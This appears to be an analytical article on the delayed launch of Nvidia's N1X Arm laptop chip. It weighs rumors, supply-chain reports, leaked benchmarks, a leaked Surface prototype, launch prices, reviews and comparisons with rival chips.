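A PC maker would have to redesign a finished laptop to change its processor. The circuit board fits one chip's package and connections, and the fans, heat pipes and battery suit that chip's power draw. Replacing an N1X with an Intel processor would require a new board and, for similar graphics, a separate GPU with its own memory and cooling.

Rumors about the N1X's power draw show how uncertain such a design can be. In 2025 the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the chip drew 65 W, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA And MediaTek May Be Teaming Up*. TechSpot's *Nvidia's mythical Arm gaming laptop may finally arrive in partnership with Alienware* noted earlier rumors of 80 to 120 W. A thin case that cools 65 W quietly would overheat at 120 W, and a case built for 120 W would be needlessly thick and heavy if the chip drew only 65 W.

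Much of the chip's appeal was the prospect of thinner laptops. It was rumored to match Nvidia's RTX 4070 laptop GPU. Club386's *Nvidia and MediaTek could be teaming on a gaming laptop APU* pointed out that this GPU can draw 115 W, not counting the processor beside it.

Even a short delay can matter because PC makers plan their models for particular selling seasons. In early 2025, Nvidia's high-end RTX 50 laptop graphics slipped from January to March, and the cheaper versions from March to April. Lee and Hsiao reported in *Nvidia's RTX 50 delay rocks notebook supply chain* that this threatened the notebook industry's hoped-for recovery that year. The N1X delay affected far fewer models, so makers could fill the gap with Intel and AMD machines. They still lost engineering time, and their unfinished laptops would have to compete with ones using newer chips. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia slips, Intel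 wins* argued that the delay helped Intel's Panther Lake processors in this way.

### The laptops planned for 2025

In January 2025, T0@st reported in *NVIDIA N1x SoC Uncovered by Data Miners* that a Lenovo job listing mentioned hardware design work on a "new SoC NV N1x". The leaker WalkingCat inferred from Lenovo's internal codes that the chip might go into a 16-inch Yoga convertible that year. The listing is good evidence that Lenovo was already working on an N1X product, but the model and year were WalkingCat's guesses.

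Dell's first machine was supposed to be an Alienware gaming laptop, due in the fourth quarter of 2025 or early 2026. Many sites carried this story, including Windows Central in *Alienware's rumored laptop could be the first to feature NVIDIA's revolutionary Arm-based*, but it came from the same United Daily News report as the 65 W figure. DigiTimes separately reported that Dell, HP, Lenovo and ASUS were preparing desktops and notebooks, according to Warwick.

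SemiAccurate's claim that Dell had counted on volume production in June 2025 fits these plans, because chips that arrived in June could have been in finished laptops by the fall. But the site did not publish the claim until October and did not say publicly how it knew. Dell must also have had doubts before June. Besides forecasting late volume shipments, DigiTimes reported in May that problems with integrating the chip into finished devices were unresolved, according to Warwick. Those problems could have been in the chip, the laptops' own hardware or the software.

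A shipping record is better evidence of Dell's progress. It lists a sample of a 16-inch Dell laptop with an N1X and an OLED screen, shipped on 20 November 2025. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's N1X Arm Chip For Consumers Spotted In Dell Laptop* (2026) credits the find to Gray, a user on X who searches such records. The entry included the label "DVT", for design validation test, the stage at which a maker checks that the complete laptop works as intended. HotHardware compared this stage to a release candidate in software and wrote that laptops normally start heading for shops around this point.

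Dell's laptop took almost eleven more months. Its design was evidently well advanced by November, so Dell's own hardware work probably explains little of the remaining delay unless validation uncovered a serious problem. The forecasts of a launch in early 2026 also look less careless, because anyone who knew that Dell had a laptop at this stage could reasonably have expected it in shops within a few months.

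The record also included the label "ES2", which HotHardware took to mean a second generation of engineering samples. These may have been the revised chips that supply-chain sources mentioned in July. But chip companies can also issue new samples that differ only in settings or packaging, so the label does not prove that Nvidia had ordered new masks.

The Alienware laptop did not lead the N1X launch. In October 2025, the leaker Moore's Law Is Dead still expected a 16-inch model in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Dell Alienware gaming laptop with Nvidia N1X APU reportedly coming in 2026* (Murtaza, 2025). Gizmodo reported that Alienware showed a light gaming laptop at CES in January 2026 but would not explain it or let journalists photograph it. That laptop may have contained an N1X, but Gizmodo's account does not confirm this.

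Dell instead took pre-orders for a laptop for creative work, the XPS 16, rather than a gaming laptop. The XPS 16 is probably the successor to the sample Dell shipped in November, when it called such laptops "Premium". It had returned to the "XPS" name by CES. Choosing creative work over gaming made sense while some popular games still would not run, but Dell may have had other reasons.

### Whether weak demand caused the delay

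In July 2025, DigiTimes' sources described a weakening market for notebooks of all kinds, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA and MediaTek delay AI PC processor launch to 2026*, while Commercial Times focused on disappointing sales of Windows on Arm machines. Club386 added that the US tariffs of spring 2025 had hurt demand, and pointed to Qualcomm's performance as a sign that buyers had little interest in AI PCs.

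These accounts gave no shipment figures for the N1X's part of the market. The claim that demand was weak for notebooks in general looks doubtful, because IDC found that worldwide PC shipments grew in 2025, helped by the end of Windows 10 support that October. But shipments can overstate what people are buying, since PC makers also sent machines to the United States early to avoid tariffs. The claim that demand was weak for Windows on Arm is more convincing. Laptops with Qualcomm's Arm chips had been on sale for years without becoming popular, and Nvidia's partners had reason to fear the same result.

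Even so, weak demand does not usually delay a finished product by a year. A PC maker that expects poor sales can order fewer chips or cancel some models. By the summer of 2025, Nvidia and its partners had already paid for much of the design work, and waiting would not recover that money.

DigiTimes reported a change of plan that would fit weak demand. According to Tom's Guide, the companies had originally aimed at both premium consumers and businesses, but would now start with business machines and turn to consumers once demand recovered. The first RTX Spark laptops were instead for creators, gamers and developers, so either the plan changed again or the sources were wrong.

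Dell's November sample is also hard to reconcile with a delay caused mainly by demand, because someone was still paying to validate a laptop with this chip four months after the reports. When the laptops went on sale, high memory prices had made them harder to sell than they would have been in 2025, so a company waiting for better conditions would be unlikely to have chosen that time.

The best counterargument is that the market for this kind of laptop had improved. According to Tech Times' *NVIDIA RTX Spark Brings Blackwell AI To Windows Laptops This Fall* (2026), people increasingly used AI agents for tasks such as drafting email and editing video, and running them on a laptop avoids cloud service fees. A machine with up to 128 GB of memory could therefore have attracted more buyers in 2026 than a year earlier, even if ordinary laptops sold badly. But the July reports did not mention waiting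 for such a change.

Late Windows work and the chip revisions were already making a 2025 launch difficult. Weak demand most likely gave the companies less reason to pay for faster manufacturing or to release a laptop with known problems.

### Launch prices

Chiappetta (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, gave a starting price of $2,599 and listed the price premium among the platform's drawbacks. Hunt reported the same price for Microsoft's cheapest Surface Laptop Ultra and $3,799 for Dell's XPS 16. AiSeek's *NVIDIA RTX Spark laptops arrive with up to 128 GB* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's launch post, gives a lower starting price of $2,399. A cheaper model may have come out after pre-orders opened, or the summary may be wrong.

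European prices show more clearly what buyers paid for memory. Timm's *Preisübersicht* compares offers in Germany, and Olšan's *Nvidia uvádí své vlastní procesory* reports Czech prices with euro equivalents.

| Machine | Country | Memory | Storage | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface Laptop Ultra | Germany | 24 GB | 512 GB | €2,899 | Timm |
| Surface Laptop Ultra | Germany | 24 GB | 1 TB | €3,399 | Timm |
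| Surface Laptop Ultra | Germany | 32 GB | 1 TB | €3,759 | Timm |
| MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | Germany | Several options | Several options | €3,449 to €7,999 | Timm |
| ASUS ProArt P14 | Czech Republic | 24 GB | 1 TB | €2,665 | Olšan |
| Surface Laptop Ultra | Czech Republic | 128 GB | 1 TB | €7,109 | Olšan |

The three German Surface models in the table all have the 18-core chip. With the same storage, going from 24 to 32 GB of memory costs €360, or €45 per gigabyte. The two Czech laptops differ by 104 GB of memory and €4,444, or about €43 per gigabyte, but that comparison is less exact because they come from different makers and the 128 GB model needs the full 20-core chip. At either rate, memory would account for more than three quarters of the price of the most expensive Surface in the table. These rates include tax and the makers' profit, so the memory itself costs Microsoft less.

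### What the memory shortage changed

By January 2026, some memory modules were selling in shops for up to ten times their original list price, according to HotHardware. PC makers buy in bulk and usually pay less than shoppers, but they were competing for the same limited supply, as were the companies that equip AI data centers. The N1X was especially exposed to high memory prices because its large memory was a main selling point.

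The DGX Spark is a good measure of the increase because it was on sale both before and after. It cost $3,999 with 128 GB of memory in October 2025. Kampman (2026) reported in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* that a year later Nvidia introduced an otherwise identical 64 GB version starting at $4,999.

Several writers linked the memory shortage to the N1X's launch, but none reported that Nvidia or a PC maker had postponed the launch because of it. HotHardware argued in January that a niche product needing this much memory would suffer first, and listed the shortage among the reasons the chip might never reach consumers. In *Dell and Lenovo laptops with NVIDIA's new CPU are launching soon*, TweakTown expected the shortage to affect both launch and availability, but named no source. Gizmodo argued that each further delay would worsen the laptops' pricing problem.

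Gizmodo's argument has held up best. The July 2025 reports did not mention memory. The memory shortage could have contributed to the later slip from early 2026 to October, for instance if PC makers had trouble getting enough chips. But they still faced high prices after waiting. If the laptops had gone on sale in fall 2025, when the DGX Spark was still much cheaper, the versions with the most memory would probably have cost much less.

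### The cheaper N1

DigiTimes reported that tariffs and inflation had pushed the N1C, the consumer version, into 2026. This is the clearest report of a purely commercial delay. It is plausible because cheap laptops have thin profit margins and price-sensitive buyers, so the same cost increase does more harm to them than to a $3,000 machine. The N1C may have been an early name for the N1 or a separate variant of it.

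Shortly after the Computex announcement in June 2026, an analyst note attributed to Morgan Stanley estimated prices of around $1,799 for N1 laptops and $2,899 for N1X laptops, based on conversations with PC brands at the show, according to Tech Times. The N1X estimate was reasonably close, but the range that went on sale in October did not include an N1.

The 18-core N1X became the entry-level model instead. Chip companies often make versions with fewer cores from full-size chips that have a few defective ones, so they can sell silicon they would otherwise discard. But this practice does not make the chip much cheaper to manufacture, and the least expensive Surface cost $800 more than the estimated price of an N1 laptop.

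Nvidia has probably not abandoned the N1. In the leaked documents, the N1 had 42% of the N1X's graphics cores, close to the relative AI performance of the smaller chip on Nvidia's public roadmap. Expensive memory would be a good reason to hold the N1 back, since even a modest amount takes up a large share of a $1,799 laptop's budget, but Nvidia has not given that explanation.

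## Leaked tests compared with the machines that went on sale

The laptops that went on sale in October 2026 had the core counts that had leaked more than a year earlier. By mid-2025, leaked tests were also about right on CPU speed, but they showed far slower graphics than the finished machines had. Reviewers praised the laptops for AI and graphics but found the CPU slower than Apple's. The reviews do not fit SemiAccurate's description of a chip broken beyond repair, but they do not show whether its claims about missed targets were correct.

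### What each leak disclosed

The first reports, in January 2025, took the name N1x from a Lenovo job listing and contained no measurements. T0@st passed on a rumor that the chip was a high-end laptop part.

Useful test results for the N1X appeared in mid-2025 on Geekbench, a program that times tasks such as compressing files and editing photos. By default it uploads each result to a public database, so engineers who test an unreleased chip can expose it by accident. An N1X scored 3,096 points using one core and 18,837 using all of them. A second entry listed a GPU with 48 units, which makes 6,144 CUDA cores if each unit has 128, as in Nvidia's current designs. TechSpot's *Nvidia N1X AI PC chip leaks* also reported two groups of ten CPU cores, a GPU speed of only 1.048 GHz and a 120 W rating for the whole chip. It warned that such entries are easy to manipulate.

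The chip then appeared in the database of FurMark, a program that stress-tests GPUs. It averaged 71 frames per second at a low resolution, which Tom's Hardware considered worse than some results for the RTX 2060, a graphics card from 2019. More importantly, this N1X was running Windows 11.

In April 2026 a circuit board for the N1X appeared on a Chinese resale site. The listing didn't show how fast the chip was, and a Dell sample from November 2025 had already shown that laptop hardware existed. The documents that leaked just before Computex were more informative, mainly about the smaller N1. At least one dated from 2024, so Nvidia had apparently settled the main specifications about two years before the launch.

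The leaks after the announcement were about speed. In June, Sohail's *RTX Spark Gives Decent First Impression Of Its Performance* reported that the chip was 54% faster than Apple's M5 at running Clang, a program that turns source code into software. A leak involving a Microsoft prototype followed in July, and two more Geekbench entries appeared in August.

### Which specifications were right

| Specification | In the leaks | On sale in October 2026 |
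|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 20, in two groups of ten | 20, or 18 in the cheaper version |
| CUDA cores | 6,144 | 6,144, or 5,120 in the cheaper version |
| Top CPU speed | 4.0 GHz | 4.1 GHz |
| GPU speed | 1.048 GHz | Probably up to about 2.5 GHz |
| Power | 65 W, 80 to 120 W or 120 W, depending on the report | 45 to 80 W in laptops by Nvidia's figures, 140 W in desktops |
| Manufacturing process | 4 nm in some reports | 3 nm |

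The core counts that appeared in Geekbench in 2025 match the maximums NVIDIA now advertises, because core counts are fixed in the silicon. Speed and power depend on settings that engineers can change until shortly before launch, and each PC maker chooses its own power limit.

The GPU speed in the right-hand column is inferred from the RTX 5070, which has the same architecture and number of CUDA cores. Nvidia rates the RTX 5070 at 988 trillion 4-bit operations per second at its boost speed of 2.512 GHz, so an N1X would have to run at nearly the same speed to reach its advertised 1,000 trillion. In a thin laptop with a low power limit, it probably runs slower most of the time.

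Mistakes persisted even after Nvidia published the specifications. Tom's Hardware's *Mystery reviewer 'finds' Nvidia RTX Spark prototype laptop* (2026) described ten CPU cores that each handle two tasks at once. The chip has 20 Arm-designed cores that each handle one task at a time.

### The CPU was already at full speed in 2025

The leaked CPU scores are much better evidence than the graphics scores, because a closely related product, the DGX Spark, later went on sale. A Geekbench result for the DGX Spark under Linux shows 3,128 points for one core and 17,400 for all cores. The N1X entry from mid-2025 is 1% lower for one core and 8% higher for all cores, and two machines with the same chip can easily differ by that much.

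Nvidia and MediaTek therefore did not need the following 16 months to make the CPU faster. This fits reports that the chip generally worked but had specific faults. But Geekbench finishes in minutes and doesn't need a working display controller, so a good score does not show that a laptop could sleep, wake and run for days without crashing.

Notebookcheck found two Geekbench 7 entries from August 2026, which were later removed from the database. The 20-core chip scored 2,570 for one core and 23,126 for all cores. These scores are 17% lower and 23% higher than those from 2025, mostly because Geekbench 7 uses different tests and a different scale from Geekbench 6. Only scores from the same version can be meaningfully compared. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA RTX Spark Leak Shows 20 Core Model* compared the August scores with 3,404 and 25,957 for Apple's M4 Max. The N1X was 25% behind on one core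 and 11% behind on all cores.

The same leak suggests that the cheaper N1X has only slightly slower CPU performance than the full version. With 18 cores, it scored 2,541 and 21,776, or 1% and 6% lower. Graphics performance is likely to drop more, because the cheaper chip has 17% fewer CUDA cores.

### Why the graphics leaks were misleading

The same GPU performed like cards from three different generations, depending on the test. In FurMark, it came near the RTX 2060. In Microsoft's prototype, it matched an RTX 3060 or 3060 Ti in some tests and came close to an RTX 4070 in others. Variation this large suggests that it came more from unfinished software and settings than from the silicon.

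Clock speed was one reason. A GPU's theoretical speed is its number of cores times its clock speed, doubled because each core can multiply and add in one step. An RTX 5070 at its boost speed can theoretically perform 30.9 trillion operations per second. The leaked N1X had the same number of cores, but at 1.048 GHz it would manage 12.9 trillion, or 42% as many.

Even the 1.048 GHz recorded for the N1X's GPU may have been wrong, because benchmark databases do not always record the speed at which a chip runs. The DGX Spark's Geekbench entry lists its CPU at 2.81 GHz, which is probably the speed of its power-saving cores, while its fast cores run at close to 4 GHz. The N1X figure could have been recorded while the GPU was not busy.

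Notebookcheck reported that the N1X ran at only 63% of its capacity in the FurMark test and blamed unoptimized drivers. The site expected the finished GPU to perform between the laptop versions of the RTX 5070 and RTX 5080.

### Microsoft's prototype in July 2026

The most detailed leak came from Fouquin, a user of the TechPowerUp forum who spent about a month with a prototype of the Surface Laptop Ultra. Fouquin first claimed to have found the prototype beside a road near Microsoft's headquarters. tbreak's *Leaked Surface Laptop Ultra prototype posts middling benchmarks* notes that Fouquin later called this account "story crafting". Nobody has confirmed where the machine came from, but its specifications match Microsoft's.

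In Cinebench 2024, which measures how fast a CPU renders a 3D scene, the prototype scored 1,386 points with all cores and 123 with one. In Cinebench 2026, it scored 5,771 and 540. Notebookcheck had earlier reported the same Cinebench 2026 scores from a screenshot, so the two reports almost certainly describe one test on one machine. Tom's Hardware placed the prototype behind a 12-core M4 Pro in the 2024 multi-core test and well behind an M4 Max in the 2026 one.

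Heat may have lowered these scores. According to Notebookcheck, the prototype could sustain only 35 to 50 W at 98 to 100°C in CPU tests, compared with 95 to 105 W at 80 to 90°C in GPU tests. The CPU ran hotter on less power, perhaps because its heat came from a smaller area. Better cooling or finished firmware could have kept the cores running faster.

The graphics driver was from November 2025. Fouquin later installed version 616.00, the developer preview that Nvidia had released in July. Tom's Hardware reported that performance became significantly worse, except in the Superposition test, while TechSpot found no dramatic change in speed. Both could be fair summaries of mixed results. The new driver was supposed to enable CUDA, Nvidia's system for running AI and other calculations on the GPU, but the CUDA tests in Fouquin's AI benchmarks still failed.

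The machine was unfinished and ran games poorly. Most of the games in Fouquin's library started, but they paused for several seconds at a time while the GPU's clock speed jumped up and down. Helldivers 2 crashed the whole computer, as did a test of integer calculations on the GPU. The newer driver also introduced a fault that froze the screen. Windows' Balanced power plan almost always gave better results than the plan meant for maximum performance, another sign that the power settings were not ready.

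The most encouraging result was the prototype's idle power, which TechSpot reported as 7 to 8 W with the old driver and 12 to 23 W with the new one. An idle machine with an 80 watt-hour battery would last ten to eleven hours with the old driver, but only three and a half to under seven with the new one. The hardware was the same, so the extra power use was a software problem. With the old driver, the prototype idled at about a quarter of the power that Geerling measured for Dell's version of the DGX Spark.

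Fouquin found the laptop equally fast on battery and plugged in. TechSpot counted this as a promise kept, since many powerful laptops slow down without their charger, but Tom's Hardware listed it among the prototype's problems. Nvidia did promise equal speed, so TechSpot's interpretation is more likely to be correct.

### What reviewers found

Reviews of the chip appeared from 15 October 2026, the day before the laptops went on sale, but the early ones were limited. Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week* covered the top configuration in a Surface Laptop Ultra, though the early-access terms did not yet allow its reviewer to discuss the laptop's battery life or heat. A week of testing could also miss a fault that appears once a month.

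**CPU speed.** The laptops that went on sale still had the main weakness seen in the leaks, low single-core speed. Chiappetta praised their multi-core speed but listed the single-core scores among the drawbacks. Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark* concluded that Apple won on the CPU and Nvidia on the GPU. Single-core speed affects how quickly programs and web pages open, and it matters even more on these laptops because emulated programs lose some speed to translation.

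Almost every reviewer thought local AI was the best reason to buy one of these laptops. Killian (2026), in *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review*, called the HP model's local AI performance outstanding. Endicott (2026), in *RTX Spark laptops are being called MacBook Pro killers*, found that other early reviews similarly praised the laptops' local AI performance, as well as their design.

That praise applies best to machines with a lot of memory. The cheapest laptops have 24 GB. If Windows and other programs need 8 GB, the remaining 16 GB can hold a model with at most about 30 billion parameters at four bits each. More memory allows a larger model, but it may run slowly. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a model has to read all the parameters it uses. With memory that delivers about 300 GB per second, a model that reads 60 GB per token can produce at most five tokens a second. Many large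 models run much faster because they use only a small share of their parameters for each token.

Reviewers disagreed about gaming. In *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra*, Tom's Hardware was impressed by local AI but did not consider games a strength. Russell (2026), in *I tested the Asus ProArt P16 RTX Spark*, praised gaming performance after two weeks and compared the laptop to a MacBook Pro that can play games. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each reviewer was comparing the chip with. It is impressive beside a MacBook, which runs far fewer PC games, but less so beside a gaming laptop of the same price.

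Emulated games are also a poor measure of the graphics hardware, because a low frame rate can come from the GPU, the CPU or the translation. TechSpot noted in July that few games ran on Arm without Prism emulation, with Kingdom Come: Deliverance II a major exception. Sega has promised an Arm version of Virtua Fighter Crossroads in 2027. Chiappetta also listed incompatible anti-cheat software as a drawback.

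**Battery, heat and noise.** Chiappetta called battery life decent. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review* said battery life could be better and criticized the laptop's fan noise and weight, which it attributed to the cooling the chip needs. Neither verdict strongly supports Nvidia's promise of the most efficient RTX chip ever made, but a chip can be efficient for its speed and still need a heavy laptop.

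Neither Chiappetta's list of drawbacks nor the one in Tom's Hardware's review mentions crashes. These lists leave out minor problems, but a reviewer would be unlikely to omit crashes as frequent as the prototype's. Tom's Hardware wrote that Windows on Arm worked better on this laptop than ever before, and partly credited years of work by Microsoft and Qualcomm.

The table sets the leaks beside these verdicts.

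| Test | Leaks and prototype | Laptops on sale |
|---|---|---|
| One CPU core | 3,096 in Geekbench 6; 2,570 in Geekbench 7; 540 in Cinebench 2026 | Low scores, according to Chiappetta |
| All CPU cores | 18,837 in Geekbench 6; 23,126 in Geekbench 7; 5,771 in Cinebench 2026 | Strong, according to Chiappetta; behind Apple, according to Tom's Guide |
| Graphics | Like an RTX 2060, 3060 or 4070, depending on the test | Class-leading, according to Chiappetta |
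| Local AI | CUDA tests failed | Outstanding, according to Killian |
| Games | Long pauses; Helldivers 2 crashed the computer | Very good, according to Russell; not a strength, according to Tom's Hardware |
| Battery | 7 to 8 W when idle, or 12 to 23 W with a newer driver | Decent, according to Chiappetta; could be better, according to Tom's Hardware |
| Heat and noise | CPU at 98 to 100°C under load | Lots of fan noise, according to Tom's Hardware |

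Verdicts on the CPU match the leaked tests, while graphics and AI performance improved greatly. This suggests that much of the visible progress between July and October came from drivers and firmware. The prototype was already a late version of the hardware, and a respin of the chip in those three months would not have left enough time to build and ship laptops.

Even reviewers who liked the chip doubted that most people needed it. Hardawar (2026) wrote in Engadget's *ASUS ProArt P16 review* on 23 October that the platform was off to a good start but this laptop was only for AI enthusiasts. Tom's Hardware saw nothing new in the Surface for ordinary Windows users. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Nvidia's RTX Spark mini PC* called the desktop version brilliant but its extra cost unnecessary for most buyers.

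### Testing SemiAccurate's claims

SemiAccurate described the chip as broken and unfixable, over its power target and under its performance target. Reviewers used several different RTX Spark laptops for a week or two and recommended some of them, which is fairly good evidence that the chip on sale is not broken in any ordinary sense.

SemiAccurate's "unfixable" claim is harder to test because a reviewer cannot see whether Nvidia corrected a fault in the silicon, avoided it with firmware or switched off the affected feature. A working laptop does not disprove the claim if SemiAccurate meant only that firmware could not completely repair the original silicon. But readers would naturally have understood it to mean that the product could not succeed, and that was wrong.

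Some evidence supports the power claim. The prototype sustained 95 to 105 W in GPU tests, well above Nvidia's stated maximum of 80 W for laptops. Microsoft's reported short-term target of 110 W also exceeds that maximum. Tom's Hardware described the Surface as heavy and noisy, as one would expect of a laptop that uses this much power.

However, a PC maker can choose a higher power limit to gain speed, and the same design runs at 140 W in desktops. High power use is a fault only if the chip needs it to reach the speed Nvidia had planned for a lower limit. A reviewer could partly test this by setting the limit to 80 W and measuring how much speed the laptop loses, but would also need to know Nvidia's original target. The early rumors of 65 W and 120 W are too far apart to show what it was.

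Reviewers can't check the performance claim either, because they can compare the chip with what Nvidia advertises but not with an internal goal from 2023 or 2024. The low single-core scores are about what one would expect from the cores that Nvidia and MediaTek chose, so they are weak evidence for SemiAccurate's claim. Phones with the same fast core run it at about 3.6 GHz, while the N1X reaches 4.1 GHz. If a fault had forced the companies to slow the CPU down, their original target must have been unusually high.

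### How the chip compares with its rivals

In June 2026, before any RTX Spark laptop was available to test, Notebookcheck's *Nvidia N1X far behind Apple M5 Max* used results from the GB10 to estimate how the N1X would compare with its rivals. The table combines the article's Geekbench 6 scores for the other chips with the leaked N1X scores from 2025. The finished laptops may score a few percent higher or lower.

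| Chip | One core | All cores | N1X on one core | N1X on all cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 Max | 4,335 | 29,256 | 29% slower | 36% slower |
| Apple M5 Pro, 18 cores | 4,295 | 28,436 | 28% slower | 34% slower |
| Apple M5, in a MacBook Air | 4,195 | 16,995 | 26% slower | 11% faster |
| Snapdragon X2 Elite (model X2E-94-100) | 3,826 | 23,204 | 19% slower | 19% slower |
| Intel Core Ultra 9 290HX Plus | 3,147 | 19,855 | 2% slower | 5% slower |
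| Nvidia N1X, 2025 leak | 3,096 | 18,837 | | |
| AMD Ryzen AI 9 HX 470 | 2,958 | 16,116 | 5% faster | 17% faster |
| Intel Core Ultra X7 358H | 2,860 | 16,719 | 8% faster | 13% faster |

The comparison depends heavily on the task. The N1X beat the basic M5 by 11% here but by 54% in Sohail's Clang test, because building software can keep all 20 cores busy. Sohail's headline puts the N1X slightly behind the M5 Pro in the Clang test, but another line in the article puts it ahead.

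The comparison is more favorable for graphics. Notebookcheck expected the N1X's graphics performance to fall between that of the laptop RTX 5070 and 5070 Ti. The site tested rivals with Steel Nomad, a demanding graphics benchmark, and with the game Baldur's Gate 3 at its Ultra setting.

| Graphics | Steel Nomad score | Baldur's Gate 3, frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 Max | 4,392 | 135 |
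| Nvidia RTX 5070 Ti, laptop version | 3,741 | 159 |
| Nvidia RTX 5070, laptop version | Not listed | 127 |
| Apple M5 Pro | 2,323 | 84 |
| N1X prototype, July 2026 | About 2,000 to 2,100 | Not tested |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 1,874 | 85 |
| Snapdragon X2 Elite | 1,264 | 43 |

Fouquin measured 20 to 21 frames per second on the prototype, and the score given here is that figure multiplied by 100, which is how Steel Nomad converts average frame rates to scores. Even with poor drivers, the N1X was faster than AMD's and Qualcomm's built-in graphics, but little more than half as fast as an RTX 5070 Ti laptop. The prototype's clock speed was unstable, so its score is a cautious estimate for the finished product.

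### What the wait cost

The N1X's Arm cores would not have been new even if the chip had launched on its original schedule. Arm introduced the Cortex-X925 and Cortex-A725 in May 2024 and announced the next generation in September 2025. By October 2026, the N1X's core designs were more than two years old.

The delay hurt the N1X most clearly in comparison with Qualcomm's chips. Qualcomm's best laptop chip in autumn 2025, the Snapdragon X Elite, typically scored a little under 3,000 on one core and around 15,000 on all cores in Geekbench 6. The N1X would have been slightly faster on one core and about 25% faster on all cores. By the time it went on sale, Qualcomm had the X2 Elite, and the N1X was 19% slower in both tests than the model Notebookcheck measured, though it kept a large lead in graphics. X2 Elite laptops were arriving in early 2026, so even an N1X launched on time would have led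 Windows on Arm in CPU speed for only a few months.

Apple would have been ahead on single-core speed in either year. In autumn 2025 the N1X would have competed with the M4 Pro, the M4 Max and the new base M5. TweakTown's *RTX Spark multi-core CPU benchmarks outperform AMD's 'Strix Halo'* placed the leaked N1X behind even the M4 Pro in multi-core speed. Apple introduced the M5 Pro and M5 Max in 2026, before Nvidia's laptops arrived. The gap grew, but comparing the 11% deficit against the M4 Max with the 36% deficit against the M5 Max would exaggerate the growth, because those figures come from different versions of Geekbench.

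Intel gained much less from the delay. The August leak put the N1X ahead of Intel's 2025 Core Ultra 9 275HX in multi-core speed, and the newer 290HX Plus is only slightly faster than the N1X in Geekbench 6. Intel's Panther Lake chips, such as the X7 358H, are slower in these tests, so any advantage they gained from the delay came more from availability, price or battery life than from speed.

AMD benefited mainly because its Ryzen AI Max+ 395 went on sale in early 2025, more than a year and a half before the N1X. Like the N1X, it combines a large GPU with up to 128 GB of shared memory, so people who wanted to run large AI models on a Windows laptop could buy it while Nvidia's chip was unavailable. The N1X beat AMD's chip in both the Clang test and the August Geekbench leak, and it probably has much faster graphics.

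The delay hurt the GPU least, because Nvidia's newest consumer graphics cards still used Blackwell at CES 2026. The CPU became less competitive, but emulation and game compatibility improved after 2025, which partly made up for it.
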